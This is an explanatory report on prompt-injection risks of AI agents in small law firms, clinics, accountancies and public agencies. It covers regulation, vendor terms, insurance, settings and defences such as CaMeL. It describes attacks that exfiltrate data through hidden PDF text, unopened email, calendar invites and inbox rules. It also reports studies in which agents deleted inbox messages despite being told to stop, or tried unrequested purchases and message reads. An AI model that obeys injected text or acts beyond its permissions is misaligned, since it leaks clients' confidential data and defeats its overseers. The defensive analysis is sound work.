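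An accountancy must therefore check whether it needs a client's consent before giving their return to an AI vendor. The regulations let a preparer share information without consent with another US preparer, or with certain companies that provide supporting services such as tax software, to prepare the return. An agent built into tax software fits that exception fairly well, but a general assistant connected to the whole client folder fits it less well. The accountancy normally needs consent before sending the data to a preparer or service outside the United States, or letting a vendor use the returns for its own purposes, such as training a model.

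A valid consent names the recipient, the information and the purpose, and the client must sign it before the disclosure. A general line in an engagement letter about "using technology" is unlikely to be enough. A cautious firm would get consent for any agent that isn't clearly part of the tax software, though for a firm with 800 clients that would be a lot of work in March.

Accounting bodies mostly rely on their existing standards to cover agents. Since 2024, the AICPA, the main US professional body, has told members in its tax standards to make reasonable efforts to protect taxpayers' data and to take care when relying on tools. ICAEW, its counterpart for England and Wales, went further in 2026 by directing members to the joint official guidance on agents. That guidance limits agents to low-risk and non-sensitive work, which would rule out giving them a folder of tax returns.

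### Why small public agencies have no single regulator

American privacy rules mostly depend on the type of data, and a town office holds many types. If it runs an ambulance service that bills insurers electronically, HIPAA covers those records. If its police department looks up criminal histories, the FBI's security policy applies to those records. Housing support applications may fall only under state law. One agent connected to a shared mailbox could handle all of these.

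States have begun to set general security duties for local governments, but the duties vary by state. A 2025 Ohio law requires every local government to adopt a cybersecurity programme and to report an incident to the state's homeland security office within seven days and to the state auditor within 30 days. New York requires municipalities to report incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. A clerk who suspects that an agent has leaked residents' data therefore needs to know the state's deadline before starting to investigate.

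Criminal justice data carries the strictest requirements a small town is likely to face. The FBI's policy requires specific controls, including encryption and multi-factor authentication. Vendor staff who can see the data unencrypted must pass fingerprint-based background checks, and the vendor must sign a security agreement. State and federal auditors check agencies about every three years, and an agency that fails badly could lose access to criminal justice databases. A general AI assistant will often not meet these terms, so the simplest option for a town is to keep its agent away from police email, though this is difficult if the police chief and the clerk share an inbox.

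Public-records laws, by contrast, require agencies to keep certain records and show them to people who ask. In 2025, journalists at Cascade PBS and KNKX used public-records requests to obtain thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations from officials in Everett and Bellingham, Washington. An agent's drafts and logs could be public records too, so a town may have a legal reason to keep the evidence it would need after an attack.

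Releasing an agent's logs could expose residents' private details, and releasing its standing instructions could help an attacker design a document that fools it. States often exempt private or security-related material, but someone has to find and remove it. A records request is also an outside document, so a town that lets an agent search its files and draft the answer has to consider that the request may contain a prompt injection.

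### What changed at the MS-ISAC

For two decades, small agencies could get free help from the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC). The nonprofit Center for Internet Security runs it, and federal money paid for much of its work. Members received warnings about current attacks, help after an incident, and a service that blocked connections to known malicious websites.

CISA cut about $10 million of that funding in March 2025 and let its agreement with the centre end on September 30. The centre then began charging for membership. CISA said it would support local governments through grants, its own free tools and its regional advisers. A large city can afford the membership fee, but a small township first has to learn that the free service has ended and then budget for the fee. Many state and local bodies already couldn't afford their main security priorities, so some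 will probably go without.

Membership never fully protected agents from attack. Blocking known malicious websites works only on traffic from the town's own network, and an agent that runs on its vendor's servers may contact an attacker's site without using that network. An attacker can also set up a new address that isn't on any blocklist. The larger loss is access to the centre's analysts. A clerk who found strange text in a housing application could once ask them for help without anyone having to approve a bill.

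The law is simpler for British local authorities. The Information Commissioner's Office, which fined the two law firms, enforces the same data protection law against every council, from a London borough to a parish with one part-time clerk. It tends to reprimand public bodies rather than fine them, because it reasons that fines take money from local services.

In 2024 the UK Information Commissioner's Office reprimanded the London Borough of Hackney over a 2020 ransomware attack that affected at least 280,000 residents. The failures included a weak password on a dormant account. The British arrangement makes clear who will investigate, but because Hackney paid no fine, it puts less financial pressure on a council to act before an attack.

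### The rules compared

This table sets the US rules for these offices beside those for law firms:

| Office | Who sets the rule | Does it name a technical control? | Who checks | What triggers a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm | State courts and bars | Rarely; California wants human review before an agent sends client information out | Nobody routinely | A disciplinary finding, usually after a complaint or a visible failure |
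| Clinic | HHS, under HIPAA | Some, such as activity logs; encryption is addressable and the second login check is only proposed | HHS, mostly after a breach report or complaint | Breaking a HIPAA duty, most often the risk analysis |
| Accountancy preparing personal tax returns | The FTC for security; Congress and the Treasury for tax return data | Yes, including encryption and a second login check | The FTC, usually after an incident; the IRS asks preparers to confirm they know their duties | Breaking an FTC order, or disclosing or misusing tax return data |
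| Small public agency | State legislatures; the FBI for criminal justice data; HHS for some health services | Depends on the data; yes for criminal justice data | State auditors in some states; FBI and state auditors for criminal justice data | Varies by state; a failed criminal justice audit can cost the agency its database access |

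## What can vendors shift onto their customers?

A vendor's standard contract can make an office responsible for everything its agent does and leave the office to pay for nearly all the damage. Privacy and product liability laws give vendors some duties that no contract can remove, but these laws mostly punish the vendor or compensate injured people, so the office recovers little. Vendors also hand their customers security tasks. Small offices can do some of these well, such as choosing which folders an agent may open, but few could spot an attack as it happens.

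### What Anthropic asks of Cowork users

Anthropic tells Cowork users that they remain responsible for all actions Claude takes on their behalf, including messages, purchases, changes to data and anything a scheduled task does while they are away. It advises them to avoid giving Claude access to sensitive files such as financial documents, to allow internet access only to sites they trust, and to stop a task if Claude opens files or websites they didn't mention.

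Anthropic does part of the work itself by training Claude to refuse malicious instructions, scanning untrusted content for them, and running Claude's code in an isolated environment on its own servers. Claude also asks before permanently deleting a file, except when it is operating the user's computer through the screen. Anthropic warns that the chance of an attack is still "non-zero", and that isolation does not limit what Claude can read or do through the access a user has granted.

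The advice about sensitive files makes sense for the general public, but an accountancy handles little except financial documents. An accountant who follows the advice literally can't use the agent for most of their work, and one who ignores it goes against a written warning, which could look bad in a later dispute.

Watching for suspicious behaviour is even harder. Anthropic accepts that users can't check every command and asks them to look for unexpected patterns. But an agent following instructions in the opposing driver's PDF would appear to a lawyer to be doing routine work.

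Anthropic advises against using sensitive files or sending messages in scheduled tasks, and asks users to review the results of each run. Using an agent to file the post before anyone arrives at work goes against this advice, because the task is scheduled and involves sensitive files.

Default settings matter because a busy owner may never change them. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, Cowork is normally on by default on both plans. Team customers can run it on Anthropic's servers from the start, while Enterprise customers have to turn that on. Anthropic is making "Automatically approve" the default for new tasks on Team plans, so Claude checks its own actions for safety and the user doesn't have to approve each one. Most new Enterprise tasks still start with manual approval.

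A five-person firm is more likely to buy the Team plan, so it gets the looser settings even though it has nobody to review them. Connectors are an exception because both plans require members to approve, for each task, any tool that can change something in another system, unless an owner relaxes the rule.

### How Cowork's logs changed during 2026

When Syracuse University reviewed Cowork in February, it noted that Anthropic's documentation advised against using Cowork for "regulated workloads" if an organisation needed audit trails. The warning was still there in late March, when Cowork's activity did not appear in Anthropic's audit logs, data exports or Compliance API, which lets a customer's software retrieve records of how staff use Claude (Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (2026)).

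Team and Enterprise customers could already export events through OpenTelemetry, a standard for sending activity data to monitoring software. When Cowork left preview on April 9, Anthropic expanded the exported data to cover tool calls, files and whether a person had approved each action (Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*).

Anthropic later made full transcripts available, but only to Enterprise customers, according to its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. TrueFoundry (2026), which sells software for controlling agents, dates the announcement to August and says the feature became generally available on August 26. Anthropic's guide to the service still labels the transcripts as beta. Enterprise customers received further security controls on November 5, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). The guidance for Team and Enterprise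 customers no longer includes the warning about regulated workloads.

What an office can see now depends on its plan:

| Plan | Event stream | Full transcripts through the Compliance API |
|---|---|---|
| Pro, Max and Ultra | No | No |
| Team | Yes, after setup | No |
| Enterprise | Yes, after setup | Yes |

A Team customer has to do some work to get a useful log. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* says Cowork sends no events until an administrator enters the address of a collector, a program that receives and stores them. Anthropic wrote the instructions for "security and operations teams" and suggests sending the events to professional monitoring products such as Splunk.

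Even then, the default stream leaves out the text of prompts, Claude's replies and the details of what each tool did. It would show that Claude used a tool and whether the tool worked, but not the path of the client file it opened. To add those details, an administrator must use device management software to send a policy to the office's computers. That policy has no effect on sessions that start on the web or a phone, or on scheduled tasks in the cloud, so the agent that files the post unattended leaves one of the least detailed records.

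Enterprise transcripts solve much of this problem, and since February any organisation has been able to buy an Enterprise plan on Anthropic's website. But for a clinic that has enabled HIPAA settings, the Compliance API returns only the last 30 days of sessions that ran on staff computers. If the clinic discovered an attack after six weeks, it would depend on the history stored on the employee's computer.

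A clinic also has to make sure that its legal agreement with the vendor covers the agent. Anthropic's business associate agreement covers Cowork only on a HIPAA-ready Enterprise plan, and only after the account's main owner applies a particular configuration. Cowork can still work without that configuration, so a doctor could sign the agreement, switch Cowork on and reasonably but wrongly believe that the agreement covered it.

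### What Microsoft, OpenAI and specialist vendors ask

Microsoft's wording is almost the same as Anthropic's. *Get started with Cowork* tells users of Copilot Cowork that they "are responsible for actions Copilot takes on your behalf". Copilot asks for approval before sensitive actions, such as sending an email (Microsoft's *Application card*). But in the attack that Willison described, Copilot Cowork could message its own user without approval, and that was enough to leak files. Under Microsoft's wording, the user was still responsible for that message.

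Microsoft accepts operational responsibility for the whole Copilot application, including its models, plugins and safety systems. It leaves customers to manage how their staff use AI and gives them "full responsibility" for training those staff.

When Microsoft released Copilot Cowork to its early-access programme, it turned the agent on by default for eligible organisations and told administrators that "No admin action is required" (Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier*). Copilot can open whatever its user can open, so administrators would have been wise to check what users could access. Collab365's *Copilot Cowork reaches GA with SharePoint permission stakes* points out that small administrative teams had until the general release on June 16, 2026 to clear up old sharing links and permissions before agents became an everyday tool.

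Copilot Cowork's logging is better in one respect, because Microsoft records which Microsoft 365 files the agent used and an administrator can search those records. Somebody in the office or at its managed service provider still has to search them.

OpenAI gave similar advice in a December 2025 article about its Atlas browser. It suggested that users stay logged out of websites where possible, read confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions, such as telling the agent to review their email and do whatever is needed. A person planning a holiday can easily follow this advice, but a practice that buys an agent to handle its post does so because it wants to give that kind of broad instruction.

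Medical vendors differ in what they leave to the clinic. Techvera, a managed service provider that works with clinics, compared several AI scribes. Freed sells individual plans from $39 a month but offers an organisation-wide business associate agreement only on its group plan, so a doctor could start using it before anyone at the clinic had read a contract. Suki deletes recordings and transcripts after 30 days, and Nabla doesn't store audio by default. HIPAA sets no retention limit, so Techvera recommends that clinics get one written into the contract.

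Scribe vendors also rely on doctors to check each note. Techvera cites a study at UC Davis Health in which 5.3% of the 356 notes reviewed had errors that posed a serious or imminent risk, and 18% left something out by accident. Doctors left about 15% of notes unedited. Some of those notes were presumably correct, but the figure is a reason not to count on doctors to catch a blood thinner missing from a note.

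Thomson Reuters sells agents to lawyers and accountants. Its general terms make the customer responsible for reviewing the output of its services and for any decision based on that output. This adds little to the duties of a lawyer who files a document or an accountant who signs a tax return. The rule also makes sense for errors that a professional can see, such as a wrong deduction, but reading a tax return closely won't reveal that the agent sent a copy to someone else while preparing it.

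### The Coalition for Secure AI's shared responsibility model

A shared responsibility model divides security tasks between a vendor and its customer. Cloud companies have used such models for years, typically protecting the servers while the customer decides who may log in. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group whose founding members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), approved on May 26, builds on earlier schemes, including one from Microsoft.

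CoSAI's main principle is that every part of an AI system should have exactly one accountable party. CoSAI divides a system into five layers: business use, information, application, platform and model.

CoSAI applies the scheme to a prompt injection that gets past a customer service chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal information from a connected database. Without an agreed split, CoSAI expects the model maker to blame the configuration, the cloud company to blame its customer, and the application team to blame the model. This table sets CoSAI's answer beside the opposing driver's PDF:

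| Party | Accountable for, according to CoSAI | In the five-person law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | How easily the model follows injected instructions, and documenting known weaknesses | The model obeyed the white text |
| Platform provider | Isolation that limits how far the damage spreads | Other customers' data stayed separate |
| Application developer | Filters, and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data | No filter caught the text, and the draft could load an outside picture |
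| Deploying organisation | Classifying its data, deciding what the AI may access, and having a response plan | The agent could read the settlement figure |

If the firm used Claude Cowork, Anthropic would make the model, develop the application and run the service, so it would be accountable for most of the failures in this example. But the firm is also partly responsible, because it connected the mailbox and the case files to the same agent.

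For ready-made software, CoSAI also makes the customer accountable for the text that users enter and the application developer accountable for the documents that the software retrieves. The firm therefore seems to be accountable for an opposing party's PDF if a paralegal uploads it, but the developer seems to be accountable if the agent fetches the same PDF from the mailbox. The scheme would be more useful if it settled who is accountable for such documents.

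CoSAI assigns more accountability to the companies behind an agent as the agent does more on its own. Users are accountable when they start every action. Once the agent carries out a plan that a person has approved, accountability for its behaviour shifts to the application developer. When people step in only for exceptions, the company that provides the agent technology shares that accountability. The organisation still decides where the agent may act alone. Under Anthropic's terms, by contrast, users are as responsible for a scheduled task that runs at night as for a single command they typed.

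CoSAI's scheme leaves penalties, liability and compensation to the law and to contracts. A law firm could therefore show that the application developer's controls had failed and still be entitled to almost no compensation under its contract.

### The staff that the instructions assume

CoSAI's plan for implementing the scheme sets out 30 days of assessment, then 90 days of setup and a year of improvement. It calls for a governance committee of six, with an executive sponsor and a lead for each of the five layers, but the law firm has only five people. In an example of human intervention, an "incident commander" halts an agent within ten seconds of a safety violation. For the most independent agents, CoSAI wants the off switch tested every month and attacks simulated at least every quarter.

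An owner can do a simpler version of some of this work. Listing the agents, deciding what they may open and writing down who can switch them off take more knowledge of the office than of security. So does following Anthropic's advice to give Claude a separate working folder and keep backups.

Other tasks require a specialist, including running the collector, recognising a suspicious sequence of events and judging a vendor's evidence. CoSAI suggests that customers ask software vendors for evidence such as audit reports, penetration test summaries and the results of simulated attacks. An office manager who received all of these would probably not know whether a low attack success rate came from a difficult test or an easy one.

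The managed service provider is the obvious candidate for these tasks. Petri advises providers to write the division of AI responsibilities into their contracts, and suggests that they take on policy, permissions, logins and training. It warns that a provider can't be responsible for every prompt or every business decision that relies on AI. Petri's list of basic services doesn't include reading agents' logs regularly. If neither the provider's contract nor the vendor's covers that task, it falls to the owner.

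### What the contract pays

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. They also exclude liability for indirect losses, including lost business and lost data, and provide the service "as is", without a promise that it will be free of errors. If the five-person law firm pays $125 a month, it could recover at most $1,500. That is far less than the neurology practice's $25,000 settlement with HHS, which didn't include the cost of lawyers, investigators or letters to patients.

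An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal claims. Under its indemnity, Anthropic promises to defend business customers against claims that their authorised use of Claude infringes intellectual property rights, such as copyright, but not against claims over leaked data. In return, customers must defend Anthropic against claims related to the data they provide.

The liability cap doesn't apply to either promise. If a client sued Anthropic because an agent had leaked medical records from the law firm's files, the firm might have to pay for Anthropic's defence with no upper limit. It would not have to pay to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's breach of the contract or the law, but proving that could be expensive for a small firm.

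Anthropic must keep its business customers' content confidential, take at least reasonable care of it and not train models on it.

An employee who signs up for an individual plan gets less protection than a business customer. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the user is responsible for everything they submit and for all of Claude's actions. Anthropic may train on what they submit unless they opt out. Its liability is capped at $100 or six months' fees, whichever is larger, so a user paying $20 a month could recover at most $120. The user also agrees to cover Anthropic's losses from claims about their use of the service, a broader promise than business customers make.

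Specialist products can have similar terms. Foley has seen disclaimers in AI scribe contracts so broad that they were "essentially eliminating liability for the vendor". A hospital can refuse to sign, but a two-doctor clinic often accepts the terms by clicking a button. Anthropic can change its commercial terms by posting the new version 30 days in advance.

Vendors have a reasonable argument for capping their liability. A vendor that charges $25 a month per person doesn't know how sensitive each customer's files are. If it had to cover every possible loss, it would have to charge everyone more or refuse customers with sensitive data. Caps are common in business software for this reason, and they long predate agents. But agents increase the possible loss, because an agent can open and send many more files in an hour than a person would.

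### What the law won't let vendors disclaim

California law, which governs Anthropic's terms for most customers outside Europe, doesn't let a company exclude liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that companies can't cap the damages for wilful injury either. These rules will rarely help a customer after a prompt injection, because a vendor that tried to prevent the attack and failed has not injured anyone deliberately.

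HIPAA gives clinics' vendors duties of their own. A vendor that handles patient data for a clinic is a business associate, and HHS can penalise it directly if it fails to protect the data, doesn't report a breach to the clinic or has no agreement with its subcontractors. Techvera explains that a vendor that stores recordings is a business associate even if it claims only to pass data along, and that encrypting data so that its own staff can't read it doesn't exempt a vendor either.

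These duties have not always had much force. HHS found that the software company MMG Fusion had failed to notify the clinics affected by its December 2020 breach, according to Techvera. The investigation began only in March 2023, after the data had appeared on the dark web. MMG Fusion settled for $10,000 and accepted a three-year plan of corrections. The breach affected 15 million people, so the payment came to less than a tenth of a cent per person. Even if the company could afford no more, such a settlement gives other vendors little reason to worry.

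HIPAA also lets a business associate take up to 60 days to tell the clinic about a breach. The clinic has its own 60 days to notify patients, so they might wait almost four months without anyone missing a deadline. Techvera recommends a contract that gives the vendor a deadline in hours. A small clinic may not be able to negotiate that, but it can compare the deadlines different vendors offer.

European privacy law is stricter on vendors. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf is a processor and must keep the data secure, follow the customer's documented instructions and report breaches to the customer without undue delay. Regulators can fine a processor directly, and anyone harmed by its violation can claim compensation from it. The liability cap in the vendor's contract doesn't bind that person, who never signed it.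 The UK kept these rules after leaving the EU.

In March 2025, the Information Commissioner's Office issued its first fine to a processor under the UK GDPR. It fined Advanced Computer Software Group, which supplied software to the National Health Service and other care providers, £3.07 million. In August 2022, hackers had entered the systems of Advanced's health subsidiary through a customer account that had no second login check. They took personal information belonging to 79,404 people, including instructions for entering the homes of 890 people receiving care at home. The fine came to about £39 for each person affected.

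The regulator held Advanced responsible for a control that vendors often leave to customers. Although the attackers used a customer's account, the regulator faulted Advanced because it had not applied the second check across its systems. An AI vendor that lets customers connect an agent to a mailbox without that check could face a similar argument. The fine went to the government and did not compensate the care providers for their disrupted work.

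The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless, and no contract can exclude this liability. A court can consider whether the product was secure and whether the manufacturer supplied the necessary updates. The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes merely because a hacker exploited the defect.

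Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to their property and the loss of data they don't use for work. If a hidden instruction made a clinic's agent leave out a patient's blood thinner and the patient was injured, the patient might be able to claim from the software company, but the clinic could not claim for its lost income or legal costs. If a law firm's agent leaked a settlement figure, neither the firm nor its client could claim under the directive, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy in themselves.

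### Whether insurance fills the gap

An office that can't recover its losses from the vendor may turn to insurance. A cyber policy typically pays for investigating a breach, notifying people and restoring systems. A malpractice policy covers claims that a professional did poor work. Both could cover a leak through an agent, but an insurer could also argue that neither does.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for some professional and management liability policies, which removes cover for claims involving almost any use of AI. A law firm with such a clause in its malpractice policy could lose cover for claims over a letter that an agent drafted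 and a lawyer approved.

Other insurers have moved in the opposite direction. In 2024 Coalition, a cyber insurer separate from CoSAI, added wording confirming that its policies cover security failures caused by AI. A small office can't assume its policy follows either example, so it needs to ask its broker and get the answer in writing.

An older insurance dispute suggests where arguments over prompt injection will arise. Taylor & Lieberman, an accounting firm, sent out a client's money after receiving emails from the client's hijacked account. Its crime policy covered unauthorised entry into its computer system, but the firm lost in 2017 when a federal appeals court ruled that sending an email was not, by itself, such an entry. An insurer could make the same argument about a prompt injection that arrives in an ordinary email, since the agent that obeys it has permission to open the files.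 The office could answer that this email did more, because it took control of software inside the system.

A customer can also lose its insurance cover by giving a wrong answer on the application form, where insurers ask about specific protections. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer hit by ransomware. Travelers said the company had stated that it used a second login check but had applied the check only to its firewall. The company agreed to give up the policy.

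An accountant might believe that everyone in the firm uses a second login check and forget that the agent connects to the mailbox with a stored credential that skips it. The form would probably ask about people's access to email and remote systems, so the accountant would have no reason to think of the agent.

### Giving the task to someone who can do it

A contract can assign a duty to anyone, but this reduces the risk only if that person can perform it. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi similarly favoured placing the cost of an accident on whoever could avoid it most cheaply. For a hidden instruction in a PDF, that is usually the vendor. Only Microsoft could fix EchoLeak, for example, and a vendor can improve a filter once for all its customers, whereas thousands of offices would each have to find a specialist.

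Vendors can reasonably reply that they don't know which of a customer's files are confidential, which letters come from an opponent or whether a bookkeeper has any reason to see the payroll. Only the customer can decide that the agent needs the case files, and the customer benefits from that choice. If vendors paid for all the damage, offices would have less reason to limit the agent's access, and some would give it access to everything.

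Assigning a duty to an office that can't perform it may also do some good, because liability gives the owner a reason to hire help, buy insurance or leave the agent switched off. This works only if the owner knows about the risk, since someone who has never heard of prompt injection won't pay anyone to look for it. Liability would also give vendors, who understand the risk much better, a reason to reduce it, but a $1,500 cap leaves them little to lose from any one small office.

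The vendors' reply is strong for decisions about access and weak for detecting attacks. Log monitoring is the worst mismatch at present. The vendor has records of its agent's work across many customers and could notice the same strange instruction arriving at fifty law firms, but the firm knows whether the agent had a reason to open a particular file. The best arrangement would be for the vendor to flag unusual activity in plain language and for someone in the office to respond. On that reasoning, the tasks divide as follows:

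| Task | Who should hold it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Training models to resist injected instructions, and filtering them | Vendor | One improvement protects every customer |
| Fixing flaws and closing hidden routes for data to leave | Vendor | The customer can't see or change the software |
| Setting cautious defaults and keeping a readable log | Vendor | Small offices often leave settings as they find them |
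| Choosing which mailboxes and files the agent can reach | Customer | Only the office knows what is confidential and what the work requires |
| Approving what leaves the office | Customer | It depends on professional judgement about the case or patient |
| Telling clients or patients about a breach | Customer, with prompt facts from the vendor | The office has the relationship and usually the legal duty |
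| Reviewing the vendor | Shared | The vendor must publish comparable evidence, and the office must ask for it |
| Log monitoring | Shared | The vendor can recognise attacks, and the office can recognise its normal work |
| Incident response | Shared | The office can switch the agent off, but may need the vendor's records to learn what it did |

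## Which protections can an office without security staff run?

An office without security staff can turn off its agent's web access, limit which records the agent can open and block its tools for sending data. These are settings in products the office already pays for. Each setting works against one of the three conditions for stealing data through a document.

Telling the agent to be careful is a much weaker protection. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when told to. Martin advises law firms to rely on controls that an AI tool can't bypass rather than instructions it can reason its way around.

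This table shows the main settings for Claude on a Team plan connected to Microsoft 365. Other products arrange theirs differently.

| What the office limits | Setting | Who can apply it | Upkeep | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reading | Turn off web search, the built-in browser and the Chrome extension | The owner of the Claude account | Check again when the vendor adds a way to browse | The agent can't look up an address or a new court ruling |
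| Records | Give the agent its own Microsoft account that opens only a few folders | The Microsoft administrator, often the managed service provider | Change the access as cases open and close | The agent can't search across all the firm's work |
| Sending and changing | Set the tools that do this to Blocked | The owner of the Claude account | Check the list when the vendor adds tools | A person has to send replies and enter dates |

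### Limiting what the agent reads

Turning off an agent's web access is simple, but an owner can easily leave part of it on. Claude has a list of websites that its code may contact, but Anthropic warns that this list doesn't restrict web search, the tool that fetches pages or connectors. An owner who only fills in the list might wrongly think the agent is cut off from the web.

Incoming mail is harder to limit, but staff can pick letters for the agent one at a time instead of giving it the whole inbox. That would stop an attack like EchoLeak, which relied on an email nobody had opened. It wouldn't stop an attack in the opposing driver's PDF, because the firm has good reason to process that file.

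### Limiting which records it can open

According to Anthropic's *Set up the Microsoft 365 connector*, Claude searches all the SharePoint files the user can open, and an office can't restrict the search to one site. The office therefore has to limit which files the Microsoft account can open, which is why the agent needs its own account.

Mail needs the same treatment as files, since a lawyer's mailbox holds letters about every case. Microsoft 365 lets an administrator share a single mail folder with another account, and the same limit applies to the connector.

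Consenting to the connector also gives it permission to read Teams chats, meeting transcripts and recordings. An agent that files letters needs none of these permissions, and the administrator can revoke them one by one. But anyone who repeats the consent step later, perhaps to clear an error message, restores the full set and has to revoke the unwanted permissions again.

### Limiting what it can send or change

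Anthropic says the owner can set each tool to Always allow, Needs approval or Blocked, and that staff can't override the choice. Blocking only the tool that sends email is not enough, because the agent may also be able to forward a message, send a saved draft or post in Teams. Calendar tools can also send information out, because Microsoft automatically emails the people invited when Claude creates or changes an event. A hijacked agent could put a settlement figure in a meeting title and invite the attacker. The connector's permissions also cover inbox rules, which attackers often use to forward a victim's email to themselves.

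These settings need checking this month. Anthropic has kept some write tools off by default for offices that were using the connector before those tools existed. On or after December 9, 2026, it will turn on any that the owner hasn't set, with approval required. To keep them off, the owner has to choose Blocked. Organisations that have enabled HIPAA settings are exempt. Claude can also now send replies in Gmail, and the user decides whether it must ask first, 9to5Google reports.

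An office can turn on several protections in ChatGPT with one setting, which OpenAI describes in *Lockdown Mode*. It limits browsing to stored copies of pages and may stop ChatGPT from displaying pictures. On the Business accounts that small offices can buy online, it also blocks connected apps from making changes that conflict with its protections. *OpenAI Introduces Lockdown Mode To Reduce Prompt Injection Data Exfiltration Risks* (Chowdhry, 2026) reports that the setting reached those accounts in June 2026. An owner needs no security knowledge to turn it on, but it disables agent mode, so the office loses much of what it wanted an agent for. Any user can also turn the protection off for a single chat. OpenAI warns that hidden text in an uploaded file could still cause a wrong answer.

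### The joint guidance of May 2026

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its counterparts in the other four countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published joint guidance on AI agents on May 1, 2026. They tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and to start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks. Until standards mature, they want organisations to put the ability to undo and contain an agent's actions ahead of efficiency. They also suggest asking whether a task needs an agent at all, since dropping a pointless process may be safer than automating it.

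An office manager can apply the advice on reversibility without any training. A letter saved in the wrong folder is easy to move, and files that Claude deletes from SharePoint go to the recycle bin, but nobody can take back an email sent to the opposing party. An office could let its agent file and draft documents for a few weeks, review its mistakes, and then decide whether to allow more. The agencies also want organisations to reduce an agent's access after failures, which an owner could do in the same settings.

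Much of the rest requires specialist staff. The agencies wrote for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and they address each part to developers, vendors or operators. A small office is an operator, and the part on operating agents lists 37 practices. An owner could probably manage about nine, mostly those on approval and narrow access. The others include running several independent monitoring systems, staging simulated attacks and requiring cryptographic proof from the agent that its code is unaltered. An office can't do these itself, but it can ask a vendor about them.

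### Do people notice a bad request?

The closest test of whether approval steps work comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

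Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so a lawyer protecting a client might be more careful. But ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, while rejecting 39% of the plans Claude shows them. Most of the requests are probably harmless, but the difference still suggests that people look harder when an agent asks rarely and about something substantial.

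The details shown in the request also matter. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The request looks fine because the recipient and the tool are both permitted.

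Eighty volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them harmful. With an ordinary prompt, they approved 55% of the harmful ones. When the screen also showed the exact details, the original instruction and a full history, they approved 32.5%. With a screen that stated the consequence in plain words ("The attachment was built from raw invoice rows"), they approved 24.2%, although the drop from 32.5% could be chance. Decisions took about twice as long as with the ordinary prompt. Because half the requests were harmful, the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. People in an office where almost every request is harmless would probably miss more of the harmful ones.

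Technical knowledge does not reliably protect people from a compromised agent. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed a deception. Technical experts were often easier to fool, because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content. Warnings helped most when they interrupted the work and were quick to check.

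Yan's experiment is the best guide to choosing between Blocked and Needs approval. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Without any attacker prompting it, the agent tried seven things nobody had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action let through 40% of these. Another group set their own rules beforehand and chose "ask" for 81% of them. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Their few "never" rules stopped every action they covered.

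An office should therefore block whatever the agent doesn't need and reserve approval for a few important actions, such as sending a letter. Whoever approves a draft should check the recipient and ask why each private detail is in it. Claude's automated check can handle the routine steps, but Anthropic says it doesn't screen connector tools that a user has set to Always allow, unless the connector marks them as destructive. With that setting, a tool can send material outside the office without review by either a person or the automated check.

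### Defences only a vendor can build

A vendor can go further by giving the model that reads a letter no access to tools. The best-known design is CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025). Suppose a lawyer asks an agent to file a letter, enter its dates and draft a reply. One model receives only the lawyer's request and writes out the steps. A second model reads the letter and returns the claim number and dates. An ordinary program carries out the steps, records where each piece of information came from, and checks a set of rules before using any tool. White text in the letter might make the second model return a false date, but it couldn't add a step, such as searching the case file for a settlement figure.

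Separating the two models isn't enough on its own. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an attacker can still change the information used in a correctly chosen step, such as the address on a reply. The rules deal with this. A rule might allow text from a client's case file to go only to that client, whatever address the letter suggests. Running the agent in an isolated environment, as many vendors do, would not replace such rules. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a hijacked agent with permission to send email can still leak data in a plausible message.

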